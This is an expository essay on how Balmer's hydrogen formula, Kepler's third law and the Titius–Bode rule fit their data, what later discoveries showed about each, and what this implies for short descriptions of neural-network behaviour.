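# Compact formulas that fit without explaining: Balmer, Kepler, Titius–Bode and short descriptions of neural networks

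## Three formulas, and the difference between describing and explaining

An empirical formula is an equation chosen because it fits measurements, without being derived from a theory. Some later turn out to follow from a deeper law and others to be coincidences, and it can be hard to tell which when they are first published. Three well-known examples are Johann Jakob Balmer's formula for the light of hydrogen, Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion, and the Titius–Bode rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. Physicists eventually derived Balmer's formula and Kepler's law from theories of how atoms and orbits work. The Titius–Bode rule still has no generally accepted derivation, and many astronomers attribute it to chance.

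The same question arises for neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems. They learn their behaviour from data, and researchers try to summarise what a given network does in a short formula or sentence, often found by computer search. The summary may match the network's outputs very well without explaining how the network produces them. We already know how the formulas for hydrogen and the planets turned out, so they are good cases for learning how much we can conclude from a close fit.

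Every such formula offers descriptive compression, which means replacing a long list of data with a short rule plus small errors. How much this compression is worth depends on how many fitted constants and hidden choices it needs. A fitted constant is a number in the formula whose value comes from the data the formula describes, and each one makes a close fit easier to get. A hidden choice is a decision that also improves the fit but that nobody counts as a constant, such as leaving out a planet that doesn't fit.

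### Balmer's formula for hydrogen

Hydrogen gas glows when an electric current passes through it, and a prism spreads the glow into a few sharp coloured lines, each at a fixed wavelength. Anders Ångström had measured four of these lines precisely. In 1885 Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, looked for one number in a simple ratio to all four wavelengths. He settled on 3645.6 ångströms (Å, ten-millionths of a millimetre), which gives the four wavelengths when multiplied by 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8.

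Those fractions look like a jumble. But 4/3 is the same as 16/12, and 9/8 is the same as 36/32. Rewritten that way, the numerators run 9, 16, 25, 36, the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and every denominator is 4 less than its numerator. So

λ = 3645.6 Å × m² / (m² − 4)

where λ is the wavelength and m is a whole number, 3 for the red line and 6 for the violet one.

| m | Computed (Å) | Ångström's measurement (Å) | Computed minus measured |
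|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4860.80 | 4860.74 | +0.06 |
| 5 | 4340.00 | 4340.10 | −0.10 |
| 6 | 4101.30 | 4101.2 | +0.10 |

The worst miss is about one part in 40,000, which Balmer thought was very likely within Ångström's own errors of observation.

Balmer's formula fits four data points with one free decimal, 3645.6. That constant only sets the overall scale, so adjusting it cannot change the ratios between the wavelengths. The formula requires the first wavelength to be exactly 1.35 times the second, and Ångström's figures give 1.35002. The four lines provide three independent ratios like this to test the formula. Balmer also chose the 4 in the denominator and the starting value m = 3 to fit the data, but small whole numbers leave far less room for adjustment than a decimal does.

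Balmer's choice of Ångström's measurements matters less than the disagreement among observers would suggest. His paper includes a table of rival measurements, which differ widely. For the red line, Van der Willigen had 6565.6 Å and Ditscheiner 6559.5 Å, a spread some sixty times larger than the formula's worst miss against Ångström. But both men measured all four lines, and if one refits the constant to each man's figures separately (Balmer's averages are 3647.8 and 3644.5), the formula still fits all four to about one part in 10,000, because the observers disagreed mainly about the scale.

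However, the constant also absorbs any error that scales all the wavelengths by the same factor, so an excellent fit does not guarantee that the constant is right. A short worked exercise, *Balmer’s formula*, runs a regression on his whole table and gets 3645.3 Å, against a modern value of 3647.1 Å. Balmer's own constant is off by 0.04%, many times the errors in the table above. Most of that difference arises because Ångström measured the wavelengths in air, while the modern value is for a vacuum.

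### Kepler's third law

Kepler was after a relation between how far a planet is from the Sun and how long it takes to go round. By his own account in *Harmonies of the World* (1619; English translation 1939), the idea came to him on 8 March 1618, he made a mess of the calculation and threw it out, and on 15 May he came back to it and found that it worked. He stated it as a ratio: the periods of any two planets are to each other as the 3/2 power of their mean distances. In modern form,

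T² = a³

where T is the period in years and a is the mean distance in astronomical units (AU), one AU being the mean distance between the Earth and the Sun.

Mars, for example, has a mean distance of 1.524 AU from the Sun. The cube of 1.524 is 3.540, and the square root of that is 1.881, so Mars should take 1.881 years to complete an orbit. In *Summary of Astronomical Theory Necessary for the Study of the Heavenly Harmonies*, another part of the same book, Kepler lists its period as 686 days and 59 sixtieths of a day. Dividing that by 365.25 gives 1.881 years. The table uses his periods and the mean distances that modern accounts usually list as his.

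| Planet | a (AU) | Computed period (years) | Observed period (years) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.8814 | 1.8809 | +0.03% |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.858 | 11.862 | −0.04% |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 29.33 | 29.46 | −0.4% |

The same calculation is off by 0.1% for Venus and 0.7% for Mercury, bringing the average error to about 0.3%. The Earth fits perfectly because its year and its distance from the Sun define the units, so only the other five planets test the formula. These units also make the constant equal to 1, so it doesn't appear in the equation as it would in days and kilometres. The data did determine the exponent, 3/2.

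Kepler's hidden choices are of a different kind. He used the mean distance rather than the nearest or the farthest, and he tried a great many other relations on the same planets. In *Harmonies of the World*, he also halved and doubled the six periods until they all lay within one octave, looking for musical ratios, but found none. He then compared the fastest and slowest speeds of neighbouring planets as seen from the Sun. He thought all but one of these comparisons came so close to a consonance that the ear would hardly notice the difference. He also kept a scheme of nested regular solids (a cube between Saturn and Jupiter, a tetrahedron between Jupiter and Mars, and so on), though he admitted that the planets did not quite fit it.

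No astronomer now gives the harmonies or the solids any physical significance, yet they came out of the same observations and the same book as the third law. The third law does fit more precisely. Several of the musical ratios are off by 3 or 4 per cent, roughly ten times the average error of the 3/2 power. Kepler could also choose among thirds, fourths, fifths, sixths, octaves and compounds of all of them, so a near match to *some* consonance was easy to find.

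### The Titius–Bode rule

In 1766 Johann Daniel Titius was translating a book by the naturalist Charles Bonnet and inserted two paragraphs of his own. Divide the distance from the Sun to Saturn into 100 parts, he wrote. Mercury then lies at 4 parts, Venus at 4 + 3, the Earth at 4 + 6, Mars at 4 + 12, and the number added to 4 keeps doubling. Johann Elert Bode repeated the rule in an astronomy handbook of 1772. Converted to astronomical units it reads

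a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, and goes up by one at each step.

| Planet | n | Computed (AU) | Measured (AU) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | none | 0.4 | 0.387 | +3.3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.723 | −3.2% |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.524 | +5.0% |
| (gap) | 3 | 2.8 | no known planet | |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.203 | −0.1% |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.537 | +4.9% |

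The rule's average error is about 3%, but it uses three adjustable numbers (0.4, 0.3 and the doubling factor 2) to fit six planets. Mercury fixes the 0.4, Venus the 0.3 and the Earth the 2, which leaves Mars, Jupiter and Saturn to test the rule. It is off by 5% for both Mars and Saturn. It is almost exact for Jupiter, but only because Titius skipped a place at 2.8 AU. Otherwise the rule would put Jupiter there, at little more than half its true distance.

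Mercury is a special case too. Anyone continuing the series inward from Venus would use n = −1, which gives 0.55 AU, more than 40% too far out. The rule works for Mercury only if the doubling term drops out altogether. (Mathematically one can write n = −∞, which is a tidy way of saying the same thing.)

Even the choice of unit affects which planets fit the rule. On Titius's original scale, which sets Saturn at exactly 100, modern measurements put Mars at 15.98, close to the rule's 16. But they put the Earth at 10.5, where the rule gives 10, and Jupiter at 54.6, where it gives 52. In astronomical units, the Earth and Jupiter look like striking confirmations of the rule.

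Side by side, the accounts look like this:

| Formula | Data points | Fitted constants | Hidden choices | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balmer | 4 lines | 3645.6 and the whole number 4 | where m starts; Ångström's figures over others' | 0.002% |
| Kepler | 6 planets, one of which sets the units | the power 3/2 | mean distance; many other relations tried | 0.3% |
| Titius–Bode | 6 planets | 0.4, 0.3 and the whole number 2 | Mercury exempt from the doubling; an empty place; the unit | 3% |

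Even given only what people knew at the time, this is some reason to trust Balmer and Kepler more than Titius–Bode, but it isn't decisive. Six planets is a tiny sample for either planetary formula, and a rule with 3% errors could still approximate something real.

### Three claims that a formula can support

A person who puts forward a formula may be claiming any of three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

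1. **It summarises the data.** The rule reproduces the measurements in hand, to within stated errors.
2. **It will hold for new cases.** A new case is an observation that played no part in choosing the formula: another spectral line, another planet.
3. **It follows from how the system works.** The formula is a consequence of the parts of the system and what they do to each other.

The tables above directly test only how well the formulas summarize the data. Balmer was careful not to claim more than that. He wrote that his formula represented the four lines with striking precision, and that only observation could settle whether hydrogen lines farther into the ultraviolet would obey it. He did not suggest what happens inside hydrogen to produce the lines. Titius and Bode claimed more on less evidence. Both predicted that something occupied the space between Mars and Jupiter, on the theological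 ground that the Creator would not have left it empty. Titius suggested undiscovered moons of Mars, while Bode suggested a planet.

Kepler's case is the most instructive of the three, because he had a correct formula and a wrong account of what causes planetary motion. He took the Sun to be the source of the planets' movement, and from his theory of the causes he judged it very probable that each planet's bulk was proportional to its period. That would make Saturn about thirty times the size of the Earth, Jupiter twelve times, and Mars nearly twice. In fact Jupiter is larger than Saturn, and Mars has about a seventh of the Earth's volume. T² = a³ is unaffected by these errors because it did not depend on Kepler's physics, and for the same reason its success was no evidence for his physics. A short biography, the High Altitude Observatory's *Johannes Kepler*, dates the physical explanation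 to Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation, more than half a century later.

### Mechanism and intervention

A mechanism is the parts and interactions in a system that produce the behaviour we observe. An intervention is a change that someone makes to one part from outside to see what else changes.

Suppose a cyclist keeps a log for a month, riding on flat roads and never changing gear. She finds that the bicycle travels 4.2 metres for every turn of the pedals, and that her speed in kilometres per hour is about an eighth of her heart rate. Both formulas summarise the log, and both will probably hold next month, so more rides of the same kind cannot show which formula explains the bicycle's motion and which only describes it.

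The 4.2 comes from the bicycle's mechanism. A front ring with 40 teeth pulls a chain around a rear sprocket with 20, so the wheel, which is 2.1 metres around, turns twice for each turn of the pedals. If the rider fits a sprocket with 16 teeth, the bicycle should travel 40/16 × 2.1 = 5.25 metres per turn, which she can check. If she instead drinks three strong coffees, her heart rate rises but the bicycle goes no faster at the same pedalling. The heart-rate formula predicted reasonably well only as long as nobody interfered. The mechanism also shows that the pedalling formula fails when she freewheels down a hill, which she could not have learned from her log of flat roads.

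Nobody can move a planet like Saturn to a different orbit and measure its new period, so evidence about the mechanism has to come from new cases and from derivations.

### Why neural networks raise the same questions

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, passes the sum through a fixed curve, and sends the result to the next layer. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time, over many examples, so that the final outputs come closer to the desired ones. Large language models, which produce text by predicting the next fragment of a word, have billions of weights. Their mechanism is completely open in the sense that anyone with the file can read every number. But a person can't understand a list of billions of numbers, which is why people want a short description.

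One way to find a compact formula is symbolic regression, a computer search for an equation that is both short and accurate. A typical program builds candidate formulas from operations such as addition, multiplication and powers, scores each on its errors and length, then repeatedly alters and recombines the best ones. Balmer did roughly the same with his fractions by hand, but a program can try millions of candidates. The discarded candidates are all hidden choices, whereas Kepler told his readers about the musical ratios that failed.

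Suppose someone trains a network on the distances and periods of imaginary planets between 0.4 and 10 AU, and symbolic regression then returns T = a^(3/2) as a description of its outputs. The formula may fit the outputs almost perfectly over that range but fail to match them at 30 AU, because the network may have learned a curve that is accurate only where it had examples. Even where the formula fits, the network may not compute anything like a cube and a square root. It could instead be joining many short, nearly straight pieces that lie along the curve. Kepler's law would remain true of planets in all these cases, but it might not be true of the network. Researchers can investigate this by changing a weight, or overwriting the activity of a single unit, and running the network again, which astronomers cannot do with planets.

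## What happened when new planets, moons and spectral lines were found

The first new cases for Balmer's formula were additional hydrogen lines that other people had photographed some five years before he published it. He explained in *Notiz über die Spektrallinien des Wasserstoffs*, the original German version of his paper, that he had not heard of these lines when he was working out the formula.

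### The fifth hydrogen line and the white stars

Balmer's formula gives 3969.65 Å for m = 7, but he knew of no such line. He supposed that either hydrogen did not reach the right temperature to emit it or the formula did not hold generally. He asked Eduard Hagenbach, a professor at Basel, who told him that Hermann Wilhelm Vogel and William Huggins had measured several more lines in the violet and ultraviolet. Vogel had photographed glowing hydrogen in glass tubes and put this fifth line at 3969 Å, within 0.02% of the formula's value.

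Balmer's formula was also relevant to a dispute about white stars such as Vega and Sirius. Calcium has a line at 3968.1 Å that normally comes with a partner, but in these stars the line is strong and the partner is faint or missing. Norman Lockyer concluded that the stars' heat splits calcium into two substances, while Vogel thought the line was hydrogen's. Balmer's formula, which he had built without knowing of the question, requires a hydrogen line at almost the same wavelength.

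Huggins, in *On the Photographic Spectra of Stars* (1880), listed twelve strong lines in the white stars. Two were among Ångström's four, so the other ten were new cases. Here are six of them, computed with Balmer's original constant.

| m | Computed (Å) | Huggins (Å) | Miss (Å) | Miss (%) | Distance to the next computed line (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3969.65 | 3968 | +1.7 | +0.04 | 81 |
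| 8 | 3888.64 | 3887.5 | +1.1 | +0.03 | 54 |
| 10 | 3797.50 | 3795 | +2.5 | +0.07 | 27 |
| 12 | 3749.76 | 3745 | +4.8 | +0.13 | 16 |
| 14 | 3721.55 | 3717.5 | +4.1 | +0.11 | 10 |
| 16 | 3703.46 | 3699 | +4.5 | +0.12 | 7 |

In percentage terms the fit looks excellent, but the errors tend to grow with m. In a follow-up of January 1885, *Zweite Notiz über die Spectrallinien des Wasserstoffs*, Balmer credited Hagenbach with noticing this. Changing the constant cannot remove the trend, because the constant only sets the overall scale.

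The last column shows why a small percentage can mislead. The lines crowd together as they approach 3645.6 Å, and Huggins's 3699 is closer to the formula's value for m = 17 (3696.8) than to its value for m = 16. One can match it to m = 16 only by counting the lines in order and assuming that Huggins missed none. The fifth line was a far better test, since the formula predicts no other line within 80 Å of it.

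Either the formula was gradually failing, a possibility Balmer had left open in his first paper, or Huggins's wavelengths had a growing error. His photographed spectrum was about half an inch long, so 4 Å was less than a tenth of a millimetre on the plate. In *Balmer'sche Formel für Wasserstofflinien* (1890), Hagenbach, now using his full surname, Hagenbach-Bischoff, compared the formula with Alfred Cornu's newer measurements of hydrogen's ultraviolet lines and Gustav Müller and Paul Kempf's of the solar spectrum. Both sets agreed strikingly well with the formula, although they needed slightly different constants, 3645.3 and 3646.2, because the observers used slightly different scales. If the formula had been failing at high m, Cornu's measurements should have shown the same growing discrepancy, so the fault was probably in Huggins's wavelengths.

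Astronomers kept finding lines where Balmer's formula predicted them. Huggins was unsure of the last two lines in the series from his early photographs of Sirius, but later photographs showed both distinctly, as Huggins and Huggins reported in *On a new group of lines in the photographic spectrum of Sirius* (1890). By 1913 astronomers had found thirty-three lines of Balmer's series in the light of stars and other celestial bodies, according to the philosopher of science John Norton in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*.

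An older idea about the same four lines failed as more lines were added. Physicists had hoped that the lines were harmonics of a single fundamental, like the notes of a string. The wavelengths of the red and violet lines are in the ratio 8 to 5, and those of the red and blue-green lines 27 to 20, so these three lines fit as harmonics number 20, 27 and 32. With Balmer's exact ratios, adding the remaining line raises the numbers to 500, 675, 756 and 800, and adding the fifth line raises them to between 24,500 and 40,500. Neighbouring harmonics are then only 0.1 to 0.3 Å apart, so some harmonic will match almost any line. Balmer rejected the idea because each added line required a much longer fundamental wavelength, and the huge numbers explained nothing. His own formula fit the fifth line without any change.

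### Rydberg's formula and the other hydrogen series

Balmer suspected that hydrogen had further series of lines. He wrote his fractions in the general form m²/(m² − n²), where n = 2 gives the known lines, and remarked that nobody had yet seen any for n = 3 or n = 4. His formula was right for the known series, but he extended it to the others in the wrong way. Taken literally, with the constant 3645.6 Å unchanged, it puts the first line for n = 3 at 3645.6 × 16/7, or 8,333 Å. The real line is at about 18,750 Å.

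The Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg found the right extension in the late 1880s. He worked with 1/λ, the number of waves that fit into a given length, and in those terms Balmer's formula becomes

1/λ = (4/3645.6) × (1/4 − 1/m²)

The 1/4 is 1/2², and 4/3645.6 is 1/911.4, so the natural extension is

1/λ = R × (1/n² − 1/m²)

where R, now called the Rydberg constant, is 1/911.4 per ångström. For n = 2 this is exactly Balmer's formula. No measurement of the lines he knew, however precise, could have shown which extension was right.

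| Series | n | Reported | First line, computed (Å) | Modern value (Å) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyman | 1 | 1906–1914 | 1,215.2 | 1,215.7 | −0.04% |
| Paschen | 3 | 1908 | 18,749 | 18,750 | −0.01% |
| Brackett | 4 | 1922 | 40,507 | 40,510 | −0.01% |
| Pfund | 5 | 1924 | 74,569 | 74,600 | −0.04% |

The Lyman and Pfund values are for a vacuum, and Balmer's constant came from measurements in air, which accounts for most of the 0.04%. Balmer's four lines run from 4101 to 6562 Å. The longest wavelength in this table is about sixty times the shortest, and the only number in the calculation that came from a measurement is still his 3645.6. (Astronomers also credited hydrogen with two series that turned out to be helium's.)

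In 1908 Walther Ritz showed how to predict new lines without using even that number. If two lines share a term in Rydberg's formula, the difference between their values of 1/λ is the value of 1/λ for a third line. Ångström's red and blue-green lines, at 6562.10 and 4860.74 Å, share the term 1/2², and the difference between their values of 1/λ gives a line at 18,748 Å, the first of the Paschen series. Norton recounts that Ritz reported in the same paper that Friedrich Paschen had written to say he had observed this line. Any two of the three lines determine the third, and Norton argues that hydrogen's lines support one another in a dense network of such relations.

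The constant R also appeared in the spectra of other elements. In 1896 Balmer, in *Eine neue Formel für Spektralwellen*, fitted the series of lithium and helium with a formula that had three free constants per series. One combination of these constants corresponds to hydrogen's 911.4. For helium it ranged from about 905 to 913, and for lithium it was 906 or 914 depending on which lines he used for the fit. All these values are within 1% of hydrogen's, although the fitting did not require it. In a postscript he acknowledged that Rydberg had already published almost the same formula, with hydrogen's value fixed for every element.

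Heinrich Kayser and Carl Runge proposed a rival to Rydberg's formula that had three constants, and showed that it matched the measured lines better, although it failed for the longest one or two wavelengths in a series. Balmer objected that the three constants had no discernible relation to one another. Physicists eventually built on Rydberg's formula, so anyone who chose by closeness of fit alone would have picked the wrong one.

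### The moons of Jupiter and Saturn

Galileo Galilei discovered four moons of Jupiter in 1610, nine years before Kepler published his third law. The moons were still new cases for the law, because Kepler had found it from the planets. In 1621 he pointed out that the moons obeyed it too, as far as he could tell from the rough distances available. Christiaan Huygens found Saturn's moon Titan in 1655, and Giovanni Domenico Cassini found Iapetus and Rhea in the early 1670s. Astronomers could measure the moons' distances without assuming the law, because they could see through a telescope how far each moon swung out from its planet.

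The table below uses modern distances. Io's distance and period set the constant for Jupiter, and Rhea's set it for Saturn. The periods of the other moons then follow from the 3/2 power of their distances.

| Moon | Distance from its planet (km) | Computed period (days) | Observed period (days) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europa (Jupiter) | 671,100 | 3.550 | 3.551 | −0.02% |
| Ganymede (Jupiter) | 1,070,400 | 7.152 | 7.155 | −0.04% |
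| Callisto (Jupiter) | 1,882,700 | 16.683 | 16.689 | −0.04% |
| Titan (Saturn) | 1,221,900 | 15.947 | 15.945 | +0.01% |
| Iapetus (Saturn) | 3,560,800 | 79.33 | 79.32 | +0.01% |

In Kepler's third law, each central body has its own constant. With the period T in years and the distance a in AU, the planets follow T² = a³, Jupiter's moons follow T² = 1,047 a³, and Saturn's follow T² = 3,497 a³. The planets' formula would give Io a period of 1.3 hours, but Io takes 42.5 hours to circle Jupiter. The moons therefore confirmed that the period grows as the 3/2 power of the distance, but showed that the planets' constant is specific to the Sun. This was easy to miss because Kepler's units made the Sun's constant equal to 1. Newton's theory was needed to connect the constant with the mass of the central body.

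### Uranus, Ceres, Neptune and Pluto

The Titius–Bode rule attracted little attention until William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. The rule puts the next planet after Saturn (n = 6) at 19.6 AU, and Uranus orbits at 19.2 AU.

Bode now urged astronomers to look for the missing planet at 2.8 AU, and a group that included Franz Xaver von Zach and Heinrich Olbers organised a search. Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres before they did, by accident. On 1 January 1801, while cataloguing stars in Palermo, he noticed one that moved. He soon lost it in the Sun's glare, but Carl Friedrich Gauss calculated its orbit from Piazzi's few observations, which enabled von Zach to find it again. Its average distance from the Sun is 2.77 AU.

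| Body | Year | n | Computed (AU) | Measured (AU) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 1781 | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
| Ceres | 1801 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Neptune | 1846 | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |
| Pluto | 1930 | 8 | 77.2 | 39.5 | +95% |

In 1801 this was an impressive record. Titius and Bode had published the rule years before either discovery, and both misses were smaller than its 3% average for the planets it was built on. (How often a rule of this kind would do as well by luck is a separate calculation.)

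Ceres was a less clear success for the rule than the table suggests. It is less than 1,000 km across, far smaller than any planet, and within six years astronomers had found three more small bodies in the same region. Pallas, at 2.77 AU, fits about as well as Ceres, but Vesta is at 2.36 AU, so the rule's distance is 19% too high. Olbers suggested that they were all pieces of an exploded planet. If so, the rule could still be right about a planet at 2.8 AU, but only with an extra assumption made after the fact.

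Neptune was the first clear failure of the Titius–Bode rule, even though both men who predicted the planet had used the rule. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory gave it, and John Couch Adams in Cambridge and Urbain Le Verrier in Paris each tried to work out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. Because a heavy, distant planet and a lighter, closer one can pull on Uranus in much the same way, they had to start by assuming a distance. They chose roughly twice Uranus's distance from the Sun, as the rule suggested. They then solved for the planet's mass, position and orbit, compared the result with the observed path of Uranus, and made adjustments. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Gottfried Galle in Berlin found Neptune less than one degree from where Le Verrier had told him to look.

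The wrong distance did little harm because Galle needed only a direction. Uranus had overtaken Neptune around 1821. Until then Neptune was ahead and pulled Uranus forward, and afterwards it was behind and held Uranus back, so the timing of the change gave a good idea of where Neptune was. Other errors also made up for the distance. Le Verrier's final orbit had a mean distance of about 36 AU, but it was so elongated that his planet was only some 32 or 33 AU from the Sun during the years that mattered, close to Neptune's real 30. He also made the planet about twice as heavy as it is. The discovery was strong evidence for Newton's theory, which supplied the forces, but not for the Titius–Bode rule, which was also part of the calculation, because Neptune was nowhere near 38.8 AU from the Sun.

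Pluto is at about half the distance the Titius–Bode rule gives for the planet after Neptune. But it is within 2% of the 38.8 AU the rule gives for Neptune, so a defender of the rule could skip Neptune and assign its place to Pluto. The rule would then have two exceptions, Mercury and Neptune.

Neptune fits Kepler's third law closely. A distance of 30.07 AU gives a period of 164.9 years, and the observed period is 164.8. For a long time this comparison was partly circular, because astronomers calculated Neptune's distance using a theory that contains Kepler's law. But the Voyager 2 spacecraft's flyby in 1989 provided an independent check on the distance, and in 2011 Neptune completed its first full orbit since its discovery.

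### Kepler's nested solids

Uranus also put an end to an older pattern, which Kepler himself had published. In *Mysterium Cosmographicum* (1596) he set out the scheme of nested solids that he still defended when he announced the third law. There are exactly five regular solids, shapes whose faces are all identical regular polygons, and astronomers at the time knew of six planets, with five gaps between them. Kepler put one solid in each gap. Its corners touch the sphere of the outer planet and its faces touch the sphere of the inner one, so geometry fixes the ratio between the two. He gave each sphere enough thickness to hold the planet's whole orbit, which means that the solid has to fit between the outer planet's nearest point to the Sun and the inner planet's farthest. With modern orbits the scheme does this well:

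| Gap | Solid | Ratio from the solid | Measured ratio | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn to Jupiter | cube | 1.73 | 1.65 | +5% |
| Jupiter to Mars | tetrahedron | 3.00 | 2.97 | +1% |
| Mars to Earth | dodecahedron | 1.26 | 1.36 | −7% |
| Earth to Venus | icosahedron | 1.26 | 1.35 | −7% |
| Venus to Mercury | octahedron | 1.73 | 1.54 | +13% |

Kepler's solids have no adjustable decimals, so his scheme has fewer fitted constants than the Titius–Bode rule. But that count omits the choices he made in constructing it. Two pairs of solids share the same ratio, which leaves thirty different ways to arrange the ratios among the gaps between planets. Like the Titius–Bode rule, which is also spurious, Kepler's scheme makes an exception for Mercury. He used a circle inside the octahedron's square cross-section instead of the sphere inside the whole solid, which gives a ratio of 1.41 and an error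 of −8%.

Kepler's scheme of nested regular solids explained why there were six planets, which his third law does not. This made the scheme easy to refute, because a seventh planet would need a sixth regular solid, and Euclid had proved that there are only five. When Kepler heard in 1610 that Galileo had discovered four new planets, he worried about his scheme until he learned that they were moons. The discovery of Uranus in 1781 refuted the scheme and was a success for the Titius–Bode rule, although neither pattern was a law of nature.

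### What it would take for new cases to be decisive

In 1801 the Titius–Bode rule had two successes and no clear failures, so anyone who judged formulas only by whether they had predicted something new would have had to accept it. Two successes are few, but even many would not be enough by themselves, because the formula might have been unlikely to fail in any of those cases. A formula should be judged by how many of the new cases could readily have contradicted it. The later lines in Huggins's list were weak tests, because his measurements were barely precise enough to distinguish one line from the next.

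It also matters whether the gaps between a formula and the data shrink as measurements improve, as they should if the formula is right and the errors come from the instruments. Cornu's better wavelengths brought hydrogen's ultraviolet lines closer to Balmer's formula. The gaps for the Titius–Bode rule did not shrink. The rule missed the distance of Mars by 5%, and astronomers in 1801 already knew that distance far more accurately, so the miss could not be an error of observation. At best the rule was an approximation, and nobody could say what it approximated or how far from the Sun it would keep working.

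A formula need not match new observations perfectly, though. Norton points out that later spectroscopists found each hydrogen line to be split into several very close ones, which Rydberg's formula leaves out, and that Ritz's method predicts some lines for other elements that do not occur. These departures are small or follow rules of their own, unlike the Titius–Bode law's 29% error for Neptune.

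The kind of new case probably matters most. Uranus and Ceres tested the Titius–Bode rule at two more places in the same sequence around the same star. Kepler's law held around other central bodies, and Rydberg's constant appeared in the spectra of other elements and at wavelengths far outside the range Balmer knew. Astronomers could have tried the Titius–Bode rule on Jupiter's moons from the start. If the rule starts at Io's distance, adds the gap between Io and Europa, and doubles that addition for each further moon, it puts Ganymede 14% too close to Jupiter and Callisto 25% too close. In the rule's defence, Titius was writing about planets, and Kepler's law also needed a new constant for Jupiter. But with that one number, Kepler's law gave the periods of all the other moons to within 0.05%. Refitting all three numbers in the Titius–Bode rule to Io, Europa and Ganymede leaves only Callisto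 to test it, and the rule puts Callisto 12% too far out.

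## Deriving a formula from a physical mechanism

Kepler's third law gives no way to calculate the constant for each central body. Newton's theory of gravitation, published in 1687, supplies the constant, explains the power 3/2, and predicts the size of the law's errors.

### Kepler's third law from gravity

In Newton's theory, two bodies of masses M and m, a distance a apart, attract each other with a force GMm/a², where G is a constant of nature. Suppose a planet of mass m orbits the Sun, of mass M, in a circle of radius a and takes a time T to complete each orbit.

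1. The planet covers the circumference 2πa in a time T, so its speed is v = 2πa/T.
2. A body moving steadily in a circle accelerates towards the centre at v²/a, which here is 4π²a/T².
3. Keeping the planet on its circle therefore takes a force of m × 4π²a/T².
4. Gravity supplies that force, so GMm/a² = 4π²ma/T².
5. The planet's mass m cancels, and rearranging gives T² = (4π²/GM) × a³.

The power 3/2 comes from gravity weakening as the square of distance. If gravity weakened in proportion to distance, the period would grow as a, and if it weakened as the cube, the period would grow as a².

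Newton had inferred the inverse-square law partly from Kepler's law, so the derivation would be circular without other evidence. The Moon's acceleration provides some. The Moon is 60.3 Earth radii away, so inverse-square gravity should be about 3,640 times weaker there than at the ground. Step 2 gives the Moon an acceleration of 0.00272 metres per second squared, which is about 3,606 times weaker than gravity at the ground. This agreement to within 1% connects the Moon's orbit to falling objects, which Kepler's law does not cover.

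Step 3 treats the Sun as fixed. In fact the Sun and the planet both circle their common centre of mass, which is at a distance of aM/(M + m) from the planet. Gravity still depends on the full separation a, but the planet's circle is a little smaller, so the acceleration in step 2 becomes 4π²/T² × aM/(M + m). The result is

T² = 4π²a³ / (G(M + m))

Heavier planets should therefore go round slightly faster than Kepler's law predicts. Jupiter has 1/1047 of the Sun's mass, so its period should be shorter by a factor of √(1 + 1/1047), or 0.05%. Its mean distance is 5.2029 AU, for which Kepler's law gives a period of 11.868 years. The corrected formula gives 11.862 years, about two days less, which matches the observed period. Kepler could not have noticed the difference, because he gave Jupiter's distance as 5.20 AU, and an error of 0.005 AU changes the computed period by 0.14%.

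The same correction accounts for most of the 1% discrepancy for the Moon. The Moon's mass is 1/81 of the Earth's, which lowers the expected 3,640 to about 3,596.

Newton's derivation also gives the constant a physical meaning. In years and astronomical units, the formula for a light body is T² = a³ × (Sun's mass / central body's mass). The constants 1,047 for Jupiter's moons and 3,497 for Saturn's are therefore the ratios of the Sun's mass to each planet's mass. In the third edition of his *Principia* (1726), Newton used moons in this way to estimate the masses of Jupiter and Saturn as 1/1067 and 1/3021 of the Sun's. Astronomers can also calculate Jupiter's mass from how much it disturbs the orbits of Saturn and the asteroids, and they get the same result.

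Kepler's law alone doesn't connect Io's 42-hour orbit round Jupiter with Jupiter's 12-year orbit round the Sun. With Newton's theory, we can calculate Jupiter's mass from Io's orbit, and that mass explains why Jupiter's orbit takes two days less than Kepler's law predicts. Newton's formula also works for pairs of stars, where neither mass is negligible. Sirius and its faint companion are 19.8 AU apart on average and orbit each other in 50.1 years, so their combined mass is 19.8³/50.1², or about 3.1, times the Sun's.

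### Kepler's own derivation

Kepler had derived the third law too. In the fourth book of his *Epitome of Copernican Astronomy* (1620), he wrote that the Sun rotates and sweeps the planets round with a force that spreads out from it. He thought that bodies naturally resist motion and stop when nothing pushes them, so a planet's speed depends on how hard the Sun pushes it. Four things then determine the planet's period.

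| Cause | How it varies with distance, according to Kepler | Effect on the period |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the orbit | as a | lengthens it |
| Amount of matter in the planet | as √a | lengthens it |
| Strength of the Sun's push | as 1/a | shortens it |
| Volume of the planet, which catches the push | as a | shortens it |

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the other two gives a × √a / (1/a × a) = a^(3/2). The mathematics is correct, and the result is Kepler's third law.

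The premises are wrong, however. Planets keep moving without a push, and neither their volumes nor their masses follow Kepler's pattern. It would give Jupiter 2.3 times the Earth's matter, and it has 318 times. In *Harmonies of the World* he had made the planets' bulk proportional to their periods, and a year later he made it proportional to their distances. He could afford the change because nobody had measured the amount of matter in a planet, so he was free to choose whatever amount gave the right power. (He did look for some support, by matching the resulting densities to gems and metals, with Mercury as quicksilver and Mars as iron.)

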